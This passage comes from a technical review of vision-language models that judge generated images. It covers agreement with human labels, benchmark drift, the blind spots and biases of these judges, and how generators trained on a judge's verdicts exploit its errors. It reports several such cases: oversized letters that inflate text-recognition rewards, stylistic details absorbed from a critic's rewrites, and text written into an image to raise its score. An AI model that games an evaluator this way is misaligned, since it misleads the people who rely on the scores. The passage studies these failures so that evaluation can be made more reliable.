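The first two rows come from the same judge and the same images, but they differ by more than six points because one counts items and the other counts whole images. Spearman correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the images matches the ranking from the labels. A judge that gave every image 20 points too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1, but its pass-or-fail verdicts could be badly wrong.

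Prevalence explains part of the gap between the first and third rows. The published kappas imply that chance would produce 69% agreement in Yu and colleagues' test but only 59% in Zheng and colleagues'. Correlations also depend on the mix of images, because images that range from excellent to terrible are easier to rank than images that are all good.

The difficulty of the questions can affect agreement with labels more than the choice of judge does. Qwen3-VL-8B reached a kappa of 0.81 on questions about left and right, while Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, reached only 0.47 on the harder task of comparing details across several reference pictures.

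Agreement also depends on the information a judge receives. Yu and colleagues compared their checklist method with VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, by measuring how closely each method's scores followed human pass rates. Across three fields of knowledge, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.74 and 0.85 for the checklist method and between 0.03 and 0.16 for VQAScore. The checklist specified what a correct picture should contain, which VQAScore had to infer from the prompt alone.

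Researchers sometimes also use the same labels to develop a judge and to test it. Yu and colleagues refined their judge's instructions on 240 of the 480 cases, so the 94.5% may be too high for new cases. Zhang and colleagues compared four judges, chose the best, and published its kappa on the same labels they had used to choose it. They had 2,400 labels and the best judge had a clear lead, so this probably inflated the kappa only slightly.

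The same judge can produce different results with the same settings. When Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview again, item agreement fell from 94.5% to 91.7%, so errors rose by about half. Two other judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, reached 92.2% and 91.3%. Recall on failures was lower in all three later runs than in the original, at between 69% and 74%. A weaker second run would be expected if the researchers stopped revising the instructions after a run that happened to go well. A difference of two or three points between judges in separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better, unless each study repeats its test.

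### Ranking generators and judging single images

A judge can rank generators correctly even if it misjudges many of their images. Suppose a prompt asks for pigs jumping over sheep, and 70% of one generator's images show this, compared with 60% of another's. A judge with 80% recall and 80% specificity gets one image in five wrong. On average, it would report rates of 62% and 56%, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. It would rank the two generators correctly more than 99% of the time with 1,000 images from each, and about 81% of the time with 100 from each.

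This works only if the judge makes errors at similar rates for both generators. If the better generator drew jumps from unusual angles, and the judge's recall on its images fell to 65%, that generator's reported rate would be 51.5%. It would then appear worse than the other, however many images the judge examined.

Kamath and colleagues report that on GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA's per-atom averages ranked all eight generators in the same order as the human labels. The gap between the best and worst generators was 42 points by the judge's scores and 51 by the human labels.

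*ImagenWorld* shows that a judge can match people's average rating of a generator while agreeing only weakly with them on its individual images. For text-to-image prompts, people gave GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI generator, an average of 0.91, and the judge gave it 0.92. Both ranked it first among ten generators. But the correlation between people's and the judge's ratings of its individual images was only 0.39, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other nine generators.

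This is partly because nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images were good, which left only small differences to rank. People also agreed with each other less about these images. Still, a developer who used this judge to pick GPT-Image-1's best images would get much less help than its accurate average suggests.

Rankings usually change little when a different judge is used. Yu and colleagues ranked ten generators with the original judge, then compared that ranking with those from a repeated run and two other judges. Each agreed with the original on about 41 of the 45 pairs of generators, and no generator moved more than two places. However, this comparison would not reveal errors that the judges share. In a more direct check, people corrected the verdicts on 50 images from five generators. The top generator stayed first, but second and third swapped places.

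Zheng and colleagues found that the top three generators were the same whether Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5.4 was the judge. The next three, which were within 1.3 points of each other under Gemini-3-Pro, changed order. Scores changed more than rankings did. For example, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 80.4% for avoiding unrequested changes under Gemini-3-Pro and 72.0% under GPT-5.4.

### How far researchers trust the judges

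Zheng and colleagues conclude that their results support using judges as "scalable proxies for human evaluation" on their benchmark. Yu and colleagues consider their judge reliable enough to compare generators, though they note that it still makes errors. The case for this view is that the best judges agree substantially with people, different judges produce similar rankings, and people don't fully agree with each other either. Collecting human labels for every new generator would also cost far more than using a judge.

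*ImagenWorld* reaches a narrower conclusion, accepting the judge for broad criteria such as relevance and aesthetic quality but relying on people for detailed criteria such as visual defects. Its annotators also marked which objects and parts of an image were wrong, and the paper considers judges inadequate for this kind of explanation. For example, a rating of 3 out of 5 may be accurate but does not identify a specific defect, such as a hand with six fingers.

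The two positions overlap, since Zheng and colleagues also say that automatic evaluation can't fully replace people, particularly on creativity and cultural nuance. They used manual filtering to build their benchmark because current models make mistakes with subtle visual differences.

The evidence for using judges to rank generators with clearly different scores is fairly strong, but the evidence for relying on their verdicts on single images is much weaker. A judge that misses a fifth of the failures, as in Yu and colleagues' test, would let many faulty images into a training set, even if it ranked the generators perfectly.

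### The GenEval audit

Benchmark drift is a growing gap between an automatic score and human judgment as generators change. The clearest measured case is Kamath and colleagues' audit of GenEval, whose grading doesn't use a VLM. The benchmark has 553 short prompts that test single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and colours assigned to particular objects. An automatic pipeline grades the images in several steps:

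1. A detector trained on COCO photographs finds and outlines the objects.
2. Software counts the objects that the detector found.
3. For questions about colour, the software blanks out the background around the object, and CLIP matches what remains to a colour name.
4. For questions about position, the software compares the coordinates of the boxes around two objects. It applies a minimum distance and a maximum overlap.

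Each step can reject a correct image. The outline of an object with holes in it may include some of the background, which can make the colour check fail. The box around a suitcase under a table may overlap the table's box so much that the position check fails. These problems seemed tolerable when GenEval was released in 2023, because its grading matched human labels on 83% of images from the generators of the time. GenEval then became a standard test, and papers on new generators typically reported gains of two or three points over the previous best.

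The audit covered eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each made one image per prompt. Six, which their developers had trained to work with expanded prompts, also made a second set from more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people checked every image against the original prompt, producing the 23,226 annotations.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | GenEval score, expanded prompts | Human score, expanded prompts |
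|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 87.2% | 94.8% |
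| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 82.1% | 96.7% |

The gaps were calculated from unrounded scores. For the two oldest generators, GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points too low, or about 98 of the 553 images. GenEval could have rejected more correct images than that, because any incorrect images it accepted would offset some of the rejections. On the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ranked third by GenEval's score and first by the human score.

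Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to newer generators, whose images look less like the ones the detector can read. For example, the detector mistook a bare dining table for a bench. Part of the gap may simply come from the rising share of correct images. If GenEval's grading had always had a recall of 87% and a specificity of 86%, its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances would have cancelled out when about half the images were correct. As generators improved, there would have been more correct images to wrongly reject and fewer incorrect ones to wrongly accept, so the score would have increasingly understated the share of correct images.

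On the original prompts, these assumed error rates reproduce the GenEval scores of six of the eight generators to within two points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, they predict a score of 82.0% and a gap of about 11 points. The actual gap was 6.6 points larger, which suggests that the pipeline read this generator's images less accurately. FLUX.1-dev also scored 4.5 points lower than predicted. The error rates were fitted to the published scores, not measured, but they show that a gap can widen even if a judge gets no worse at reading images.

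GenEval's errors also hid that the benchmark was nearly solved. When the last four generators in the table were given expanded prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of each one's images correct. Their GenEval scores, between 79.6% and 87.2%, suggested plenty of room for improvement. One of the four, FLUX.1-dev, had come out in August 2024, more than a year before the audit.

The order of the four generators' scores was also no longer very informative. Qwen-Image had the highest GenEval score and the lowest human score, but the human scores were all within two points of each other, and with 553 images per generator, chance could explain that difference. A developer who raised a GenEval score by three points at this stage might only have made the images easier for the detector to recognize.

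### Drift in VLM judges

The drift also occurs when a VLM replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues tested three judges from the Qwen family, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, on images from all eight generators. With VQAScore, each judge's AUROC was high for generators released before it and progressively lower for those released after it. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct images, so that share, which may explain much of GenEval's gap, can't explain this decline. Either the newer images were unlike the older judges' training data, or the errors in them were harder to detect.

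Agreement with labels declined less for Soft-TIFA, which asks about each atom separately. The researchers suggest that a short question about one object may be easier to answer correctly when the image looks unfamiliar, but they warn that larger changes over a longer period could also affect Soft-TIFA.

Newer judges may solve this problem, but scores from different judges aren't comparable. The company behind a proprietary judge can also alter or withdraw it, which may make last year's scores impossible to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues therefore recommend strong open models, which researchers can store and rerun, along with regular audits against human labels.

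### Training a generator on a judge's verdicts

Agreement can also decline when developers train a generator on a judge's verdicts, because the training rewards images the judge accepts by mistake.

Suppose 10 of a generator's 100 images show the pigs jumping over the sheep. Another 5 show the pigs smeared across the sheep, which the judge mistakes for a jump. The judge accepts all 15 and rejects the other 85, so its specificity is 94%. Now suppose training removes everything the judge rejects and leaves the two accepted kinds in the same proportions. The judge will then accept 100% of the images, but only 67% will show a jump.

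The judge hasn't changed, but its specificity on the new images is zero, because the only images without a jump are ones it wrongly accepts. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would still give 100%. Someone has to label images made after the training to detect the problem.

Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on scores from a judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. For each prompt, the generator made five images, and the judge scored them against a checklist and several measures of quality. Training then made the generator more likely to produce images like the highest-scoring one and less likely to produce ones like the lowest-scoring.

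Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored images increases the effect of scoring errors. If five images were equally good and the judge's scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 12 points on average. Random errors favour different features from one prompt to the next, so they largely cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent preference, such as one for glossy surfaces, would push the generator in the same direction every time.

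The correlation of 0.87 with human ratings is for Gemini-3-Flash, the judge that the researchers validated for the benchmark, so it doesn't show how reliable these training scores from Qwen3-VL-8B were. Using a different judge for evaluation gives some protection against errors peculiar to Qwen3-VL-8B. But both judges follow the same scoring protocol, so neither is likely to detect a problem that the protocol leaves out.

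Wu and colleagues describe oversized letters that raised scores from text-recognition software, an example of a generator exploiting its reward. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* shows a related effect when a VLM gives written feedback instead of a score. In the methods it examines, a VLM critic looks at a failed image and writes a fuller version of the prompt. Training then pushes the generator to respond to the user's short prompt as it would to the critic's longer one.

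When the critic rewrites a prompt to correct an error, it usually adds other details too. In one example, the prompt was "four brown monkeys" and the generator drew three. The critic's version corrected the count but also specified a mossy log and golden sunset light. Across the experiments, 59% to 74% of the rewritten prompts added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't requested.

To measure how much of this the generator absorbed, the researchers told the critic to include sunset light in every rewritten prompt but left its diagnosis of errors unchanged. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two existing methods. The share of its images with sunset lighting rose from 2.2% to more than 80% by the fifth round of training. With one method, the share reached 98% within two rounds when the researchers also updated, after each round, the model that provided the training targets.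 The generator's score for following prompts rose only slightly or fell.

The study's own method, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write a longer prompt with a blank in it. The program fills the blank once with the correction, "four", and once with the error in the image, "three". Training uses only the difference between the generator's responses to the two versions, so the log and the sunset largely cancel out. The share of sunset images stayed below 4%. On prompts the generators hadn't seen in training, the method raised the geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 by 1.9 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator.

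These scores could have been biased because the critic and the main judge both came from the Qwen3-VL family. The researchers therefore added InternVL3.5-38B as a second judge, along with GenEval's detector. They report that their findings also held when InternVL3.5-38B replaced the critic. To check the measurements of sunset and other styles, they had another model rate the images, and its results correlated with the first set at 0.98.

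An independent judge can reveal whether a higher score depends on one model's errors, but only for the questions it is given. The researchers found the sunsets because they asked about lighting. A checklist drawn only from the prompt "four brown monkeys" would not include that question, so a second judge could answer every question correctly and still miss the change.

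## What judges fail to see

High average agreement can hide errors on particular kinds of content. A judge may identify colours and large objects correctly but overlook a sixth finger, a misspelled sign or a very small mug. Researchers look for such weaknesses by planting errors in good images or collecting generated images with defects that people notice easily.

### Planted errors in FOCUS

Khan and colleagues built FOCUS, a collection of more than 4,000 altered images and written answers covering 40 kinds of change. For the image part, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image drew pictures from 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned changes to them, which Gemini 3 Pro Image then made. People checked the results and kept 1,844 pictures with a real error and 519 with a harmless change that didn't contradict the prompt. In one error, the prompt puts a knife to the right of a basket and the edit moves it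 to the left. In another, the prompt asks for one banana and the edit adds a second.

Four judges graded the pictures in three formats, each with its own definition of an undetected error:

- **Single image:** the judge scores the original and the edited picture separately, from 1 to 5. An error is undetected if the score stays the same.
- **Pairwise:** the judge sees both pictures and chooses the better one, twice, with the order swapped. An error is undetected if the judge doesn't choose the original alone.
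- **Reference-guided:** the judge scores the edited picture with the original beside it. An error is undetected if the edited picture gets a perfect score.

In the plain version of the first two formats, the judge gives only an overall score or choice. In the structured version, it also assesses criteria such as accuracy and completeness one by one. The table compares plain scoring of single images with structured pairwise comparison.

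| Judge | Single image, plain: errors undetected | Single image, plain: harmless edits that changed the score | Pairwise, structured: errors undetected | Pairwise, structured: harmless edits that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2% | 45.3% | 17.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6% | 37.3% | 24.4% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 36.0% | 23.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 31.7% | 25.9% | 81.0% |

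The undetected share measures how often a judge's score stayed the same after an edit, which differs from the miss rate of a yes/no judge. The judges scored the pictures and were never asked whether the knife was to the right of the basket. A judge could detect that the knife had moved and still give both pictures a 4, and the error would count as undetected. Any change in the score counts as a detection, even if the score rises or the judge has responded to something else. The annotators also removed edits that were too obvious, so the remaining errors are harder to detect than average. The figures therefore can't serve as recall in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

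Khan and colleagues recommend structured pairwise comparison as the most reliable format, but the pairwise judges reacted to harmless edits at least as often as they caught real errors. A preference for the original image is therefore weak evidence that a judge detected the error. The judge may tend to pick a winner even when it can call the images equally good, or it may have responded to faint traces of the editing. Structured prompts also give a judge several criteria on which to report a difference, so some of the extra detections may be accidental.

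Reference-guided scoring left 22% to 30% of errors undetected. When the researchers used a different correct picture as the reference instead of the original, the share of undetected errors fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen. They suggest that judges benefit from a more varied reference. But a judge may also have withheld a perfect score because the new reference looked less like the image being judged.

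More reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. The main tests used each judge's highest reasoning setting, but when the researchers repeated the best prompts at lower settings, medium worked best for single images, and low or medium worked best for pairs. They could not see the judges' reasoning, so they could not explain why the highest setting did worse.

Judges sometimes named an error in their explanation but didn't lower the score. To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the explanations written by the Gemini judge. Counting every named error as a detection improved the results only slightly, and mostly for single images. Most undetected errors were therefore missing from the explanation too.

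Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors in nearly every format, but it had also planned the edits, and a related model had generated the images. It may be better at recognising the kinds of errors it tends to propose. A general preference for Gemini's style can't explain its lead in the pairwise format, since both images came from the same generator. It also didn't react to harmless edits more often than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 in structured comparisons. Its lead may be real, but only a repeat with another company's images and edits could confirm it. This problem affects the comparison between formats less, because every format used the same images.

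### Small objects

A VLM reads a picture as a limited number of tokens, and large pictures often shrink to fit. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express an object's size in tokens:

*S* = *m* × *s* / *t*

Here *m* is the object's width in the original picture, *s* is the picture's scaling factor, and *t* is the width of one token in pixels. In one architectural drawing, symbols 74 pixels wide shrank to about 13 pixels. Each token was 32 pixels wide, so a symbol spanned only 0.4 of a token, and the lost detail could not be recovered from the smaller picture.

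In about 187,000 requests, researchers gave 12 models a picture and an example of an object, and asked for the position of every copy. The object size at which a model found half the copies ranged from less than 0.3 tokens to 1.28 tokens. The number of objects also mattered. Qwen3-VL found both objects when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96 of the same size.

Cutting a picture into parts and sending each one to the model separately can help with both problems. Shi and colleagues prove that this can't lower expected recall if every part appears at least as large as it did in the whole picture and neighbouring parts overlap by the width of one object, so that each object is complete in at least one part. The proof assumes that a model finds no fewer objects when each one gets more tokens or has less around it.

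Suppose a mug is 24 pixels wide in a generated frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. With 32-pixel tokens, it spans 0.75 of a token. The researchers recommend at least 1.5, so the developer would double the frame's width and height, which quadruples the number of tokens from 1,024 to 4,096. If the judge accepts only 2,500 tokens per image, the developer could split the frame into two overlapping halves of about 2,100 tokens each. Enlarging the frame adds no detail, but it may make the existing detail easier for the judge to use.

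The table shows the results of this rule on 34 architectural drawings, where precision refers to the positions that each model reported.

| Model | Recall, whole → split | Precision, whole → split | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97% → 100% | 93% → 97% | 8.6 times as many |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% → 92% | 82% → 92% | 5.2 times |
| Gemini 4 | 85% → 98% | 89% → 93% | 7.5 times |
| Gemini 3.8 | 62% → 90% | 72% → 88% | 7.6 times |
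| Qwen3-VL | 37% → 56% | 75% → 93% | 6.1 times |

The gains in recall were statistically significant for the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL. Misses were the main problem for the weaker models, but some reported positions were wrong too. Floor plans were harder, with GPT-6.1 finding 63% of the symbols in whole plans and 61% in split ones.

Zooming can also hurt performance. One common recipe rescales every symbol to 44 pixels before cutting the drawing into tiles, which shrinks symbols that were already large. On one small drawing, this recipe lowered GPT-5.4's recall from 100% to 75%. The assumption behind the proof can also fail. When GPT-5.6 received full-size drawings in a high-resolution mode with reasoning, its F1 fell from 89% to 33%.

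The guarantee covers features that have a single position, such as a mug, but not a relation between a mug and a kettle that end up in different parts. The tests used drawings, floor plans and photographs, so the gains could differ on generated frames.

### Counting

Judges miscount objects even when each one is large enough to see. *GeoScope* (2026), a method for answering questions about aerial images, summarises earlier findings that VLMs fail to count more than a few objects, underestimate large groups and tend to answer with round numbers such as 5 and 10.

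Models tend to overcount when there are few objects. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), a test with many objects of several kinds, models answered correctly in only a third of cases where the correct count was zero, and their answers across all such cases were 1.1 too high on average. They overcounted slightly when there were two objects and undercounted when there were four or more. Most errors may be small, at least for stronger models. *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) found that about 70% of counts were within two of the correct number, though several weaker models clearly undercounted.

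A judge that counts objects when there are none produces false alarms. At higher numbers, the effect of a miscount depends on the prompt. If a judge counts six mugs as five, it will wrongly reject the picture when the prompt asks for six (a miss) and wrongly accept it when the prompt asks for five (a false alarm).

Some counting errors arise after the model has extracted the right number from the image. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could predict the correct count, the count the model would write, and whether the two would differ. Strengthening the signal for the correct count improved the answers of the one model tested this way. The study used synthetic images with one to nine objects and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may fail for other reasons. *CounterCount* (2026) examines one such reason,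 a tendency to report the usual number of something instead of the number shown.

### Positions and attributes

A judge can recognise two objects without knowing which one is on the left. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) tested this by asking models whether generated pictures of paired household objects showed the direction stated in a prompt. A human evaluator was right 99% of the time, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three commercial or open models tested off the shelf scored below 60%.

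The researchers attribute such weaknesses to image encoders like CLIP, whose training on captions favours recognising objects over judging their arrangement. A smaller model reached 91.2% after training on similar pictures, so the images did contain the information needed for the task. These were 2024 models, and newer ones can do better, as Qwen3-VL-8B did on the left–right order benchmark.

Depth is harder to judge because it has to be inferred from cues in a flat picture, such as overlap and relative size. One altered answer in FOCUS says a cardboard tiger stands behind a row of cereal boxes, although the tiger stands in front and hides some of them. Every object in the answer is in the picture, so only the overlap shows that the answer is wrong.

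A judge can also attach an attribute to the wrong object, a difficulty known as the binding problem. Shi and colleagues cite work that uses this problem to explain why VLMs make more errors when a scene contains many objects with shared features. In a FOCUS example, the prompt asks for a shiny green mug next to a matte pink vase, and the edit makes the vase glossy. The vase still has the right colour and position, so a judge that only looks for a shiny object and a pink vase will find both.

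With positions and attributes, the usual risk is that the judge accepts a wrong arrangement because all the requested parts are present. With actions, the judge can instead be too strict. For example, Soft-TIFA scored the verbs in GenEval 2 much lower than people did.

### Malformed anatomy and other artifacts

An artifact is a visible defect left by the generator, such as a fused hand or a broken reflection. The rest of this part treats the defect as the feature to be detected, so overlooking one counts as a miss. If the judge were asked whether a hand is well formed, overlooking a fused hand would count as a false alarm.

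In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 VLMs on 475 generated images, each with one obvious artifact, and 356 similar real photographs. The first question was whether the image contained an artifact. The other three were which part it affected, which box contained it and which description fitted it.

| Model | Artifacts reported (recall) | Photographs accepted as clean (specificity) | All four answers right on artifact images |
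|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

People found the task easy, but the models tended towards either false alarms or misses. The consequences depend on how common artifacts are. If 50 of 1,000 images had artifacts and the error rates stayed the same, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag nearly all 50, along with about 470 good images. GPT-5.4 would flag two or three defective images and no good ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, would flag about 42 defective images and 64 good ones.

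A judge can correctly report that an image has a defect without identifying the defect. In one picture, a man with a malformed hand holds a banana. Several models reported a defect, but most pointed to the wrong place, such as the stem of the banana, and none described the defect correctly. A developer who used these answers to repair the image could edit the wrong part.

Specificity on photographs may also be a poor predictor of specificity on generated images. The researchers made 119 of the artifact images by damaging one part of a generated picture. They also asked the three follow-up questions about the undamaged versions, for which the correct answer was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 answered all three correctly for 96.3% of the photographs, but for only 0.8% of the undamaged generated pictures. These pictures may have contained other small flaws, but none that matched the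 options offered.

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, suggest that VLMs miss artifacts because their training data contains few examples, they are biased against rare categories, and the defects are often small. Part of the problem seems to be reluctance to report a defect. When language models wrote instructions for the judge, they usually told it to flag artifacts only if it was confident, which made detection worse. Close-up crops and labelled examples raised F1 by at least 45% without retraining, so the models were able to detect more artifacts than they first reported.

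Judges can also make the opposite error and reject poses that are unusual but possible. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 50,000 human figures from a 3D model, half of them with joints bent outside the normal range. The off-the-shelf models told possible from impossible figures with 48% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. They often rejected valid poses such as running or kicking a ball. When asked for the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their verdicts improved little or not at all. The human evaluator reached only 78.2% accuracy, which suggests that some of the distortions were hard to see from the fixed camera position.

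The same study had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images on six attributes and on overall quality. GPT-4o agreed with them most on whether the requested objects were present, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for anatomy and 0.35 for artifacts. People's overall ratings were closely related to every attribute except object presence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings followed object presence closely. A judge can therefore match people's overall preferences fairly well while giving too little weight to the defects that influenced them. ImagenWorld's judge was too lenient about visual defects, which fits this pattern.

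### Misspelled text and physical impossibility

Misspelled words are easy to overlook because they look nearly right. In FOCUS, edits changed "Breathe" to "Braethe" and "RESERVED" to "RESERVEB". The benchmark's notes suggest that a judge may recognise a word's shape or familiar fragments without checking each letter. If asked whether the misspelled sign says "RESERVED", the judge is likely to err by answering yes. Text errors were particularly hard to detect in the reference-guided format, even though the judge had the correct spelling beside the wrong one.

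With small lettering, limited resolution adds to this problem. For *VIGIL*, Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,269 images in which a generator had placed products in new scenes. Among the cars, 67% of the labelled changes to an object involved distorted licence-plate text. Detectors often missed these changes because the car's shape and colour were still right. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the prompt, the reference pictures and definitions of the errors, but its average F1 across five error types was only 23% to 43%, depending on the product. Zooming in didn't always help, because a logo that filled much of the reference picture might cover only a few blurred pixels in the generated one.

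Violations of physics were the hardest category in FOCUS, both for single images and for pairs. In one picture, a heavy bowling ball rests on a trampoline that stays perfectly flat. In another, a rainbow enters a glass prism and white light comes out. A judge that checks only whether the described things are present will accept both scenes. To reject them, it has to work out how the objects should affect each other and compare that with the picture. Clashes of style, such as a cartoon bridge in a realistic forest, belonged to the easiest category because they are visible without such reasoning.

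Not all of the physics errors test an understanding of physics, however. The trampoline prompt specifies that the fabric stretches downwards, so a judge could reject the image with flat fabric just by checking it against the prompt. A prompt that mentioned only a bowling ball on a trampoline would be a stricter test, because the judge would have to infer that the fabric should sag.

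## Verdicts swayed by something other than the content

A judge can also give a wrong verdict about something it can see. When a generated image of a kitchen contains no mug, the judge may still report one because it tends to answer "yes", or because the prompt given with the image mentions a mug. Researchers look for such biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the wording of a question or the order of two images, and checking whether the verdict changes. Some biases raise every generator's score, while others favour particular generators and can reverse a ranking.

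### A tendency to answer "yes"

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions regardless of the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured it with pairs of questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The questions in each pair differ by one detail in either the image, such as a digitally removed object, or the caption. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three of six benchmarks, although "yes" was correct only about half the time.

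Scoring whole pairs makes a bias toward "yes" easy to see. A judge that always answers "yes" gets half of the questions right but no complete pairs, while random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right.

Chan and colleagues traced part of the bias to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the answer. Much of the attention went to the fixed text before the image. When they moved this attention to the image and the question in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, the share of correct pairs on Winoground more than doubled. The model had apparently encoded details that its answers didn't reflect.

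A developer can also ask a question in both positive and negated form, such as "is there a mug on the table?" and "is the table free of mugs?" If a judge answers "yes" to both, one answer must be wrong, so this check doesn't require labeled images. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used inverted statements about spatial relations in this way. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat, both older models, were consistent in only 1.2% and 3.1% of cases, and agreed with 78% and 75% of absurd statements. Some of these failures may come from misreading the inverted sentence, so asking one question about two versions of an image is a cleaner test.

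Some judges lean towards "no" rather than "yes". In *VaPR* (2025), several LLaVA and Qwen models favoured "yes" on paired questions, but after further training they answered "no" more often than "yes". In the grid-world test by Zhang and colleagues, judges decided whether a series of frames showed a completed task. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successful runs, while Qwen3-32B, with one of two frame layouts, accepted every successful run and every matched failure. The published shares suggest that each judge saw only about 18 successful runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4's verdicts didn't change between the layouts, so a test of consistency alone would have given it a perfect score.

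Like any error that is equally common for every generator, yes-bias narrows the gaps between their scores but keeps their order.

### Expecting an object from its setting or the prompt

What else is in the picture can also shape what judges expect to see, as when they reported engines on aeroplanes that had none. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tested this with visual illusions, altering some of the pictures so that the illusion no longer held. The models were nearly always right about the originals but scored well below chance on the altered versions, because they kept reporting the familiar illusion.

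The generation prompt can also lead the judge to expect certain content. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), for example, the judge receives the original prompt along with the image and a yes/no question. The prompt can clarify an ambiguous question, but it also describes what the image is supposed to contain.

*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) isolates the effect of such text. Stable Diffusion 3 generates images from captions and a list of objects to leave out, and an object detector checks which objects are present. The researchers then ask a vision-language model about an absent object, with and without a hint such as "The image shows" followed by the object's name. Since the image stays the same, only the hint can explain a systematic change in the answers. A developer could test an image judge in a similar way by asking each question with and without the generation prompt.

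A developer can test whether a judge is relying on the prompt by replacing the image with a blank one. If the prompt asks for a red mug and the judge still answers that the image shows one, its answer comes from the text. The share of "yes" answers on blank images isn't the judge's false-alarm rate, because the judge may rely less on the prompt when it is given a real picture. Using a picture generated from an unrelated prompt is a more realistic test.

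Neither control shows where the judge's reasoning goes wrong. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) therefore splits a question into stages. The model first says whether the decisive object or activity is visible, then answers questions about how things in the image relate, including some that describe a misleading relation. Finally, it answers the original question. If only the last answer is wrong, the model recognised the evidence but didn't use it.

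A judge may report an object that isn't in the image because it is typical of the setting. This can change a ranking, because generators draw different settings. For example, the judge may falsely report mugs more often for a generator that draws cluttered kitchens than for one that draws bare rooms.

### Text and other marks in the image

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether changes to an image's surface could raise its score. DALL-E 3 generated 500 images of five kinds, many from altered instructions so that the images matched the original instructions to different degrees. Eight judges scored how well each image followed its original instruction, before and after manipulations that did not make the scene a better match, such as brightening the image, adding a black border, drawing boxes around objects, or writing the instruction itself across the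 picture.

Writing the instruction into the image raised every judge's average score for every kind of image. The table shows five judges' average scores for indoor scenes, which were among the most affected.

| Judge | Indoor scenes, original | With the instruction written in | With boxes drawn | Rise from the instruction across all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 4% to 7% |
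| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 3% to 11% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.05 | 8% to 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 6% to 13% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 39% to 110% |

Some of the percentages look large because the original scores were low. GPT-4o's rise of 44%, for example, was half a point.

The evidence for the other manipulations is weaker. Hwang and colleagues counted a manipulation as successful if the average score rose at all. GPT-4o-mini, the most robust judge by this measure, gave higher averages in 65% of the combinations of manipulation and image type. But if the manipulations had no effect and its scores varied randomly, the average would rise in about half of the combinations.

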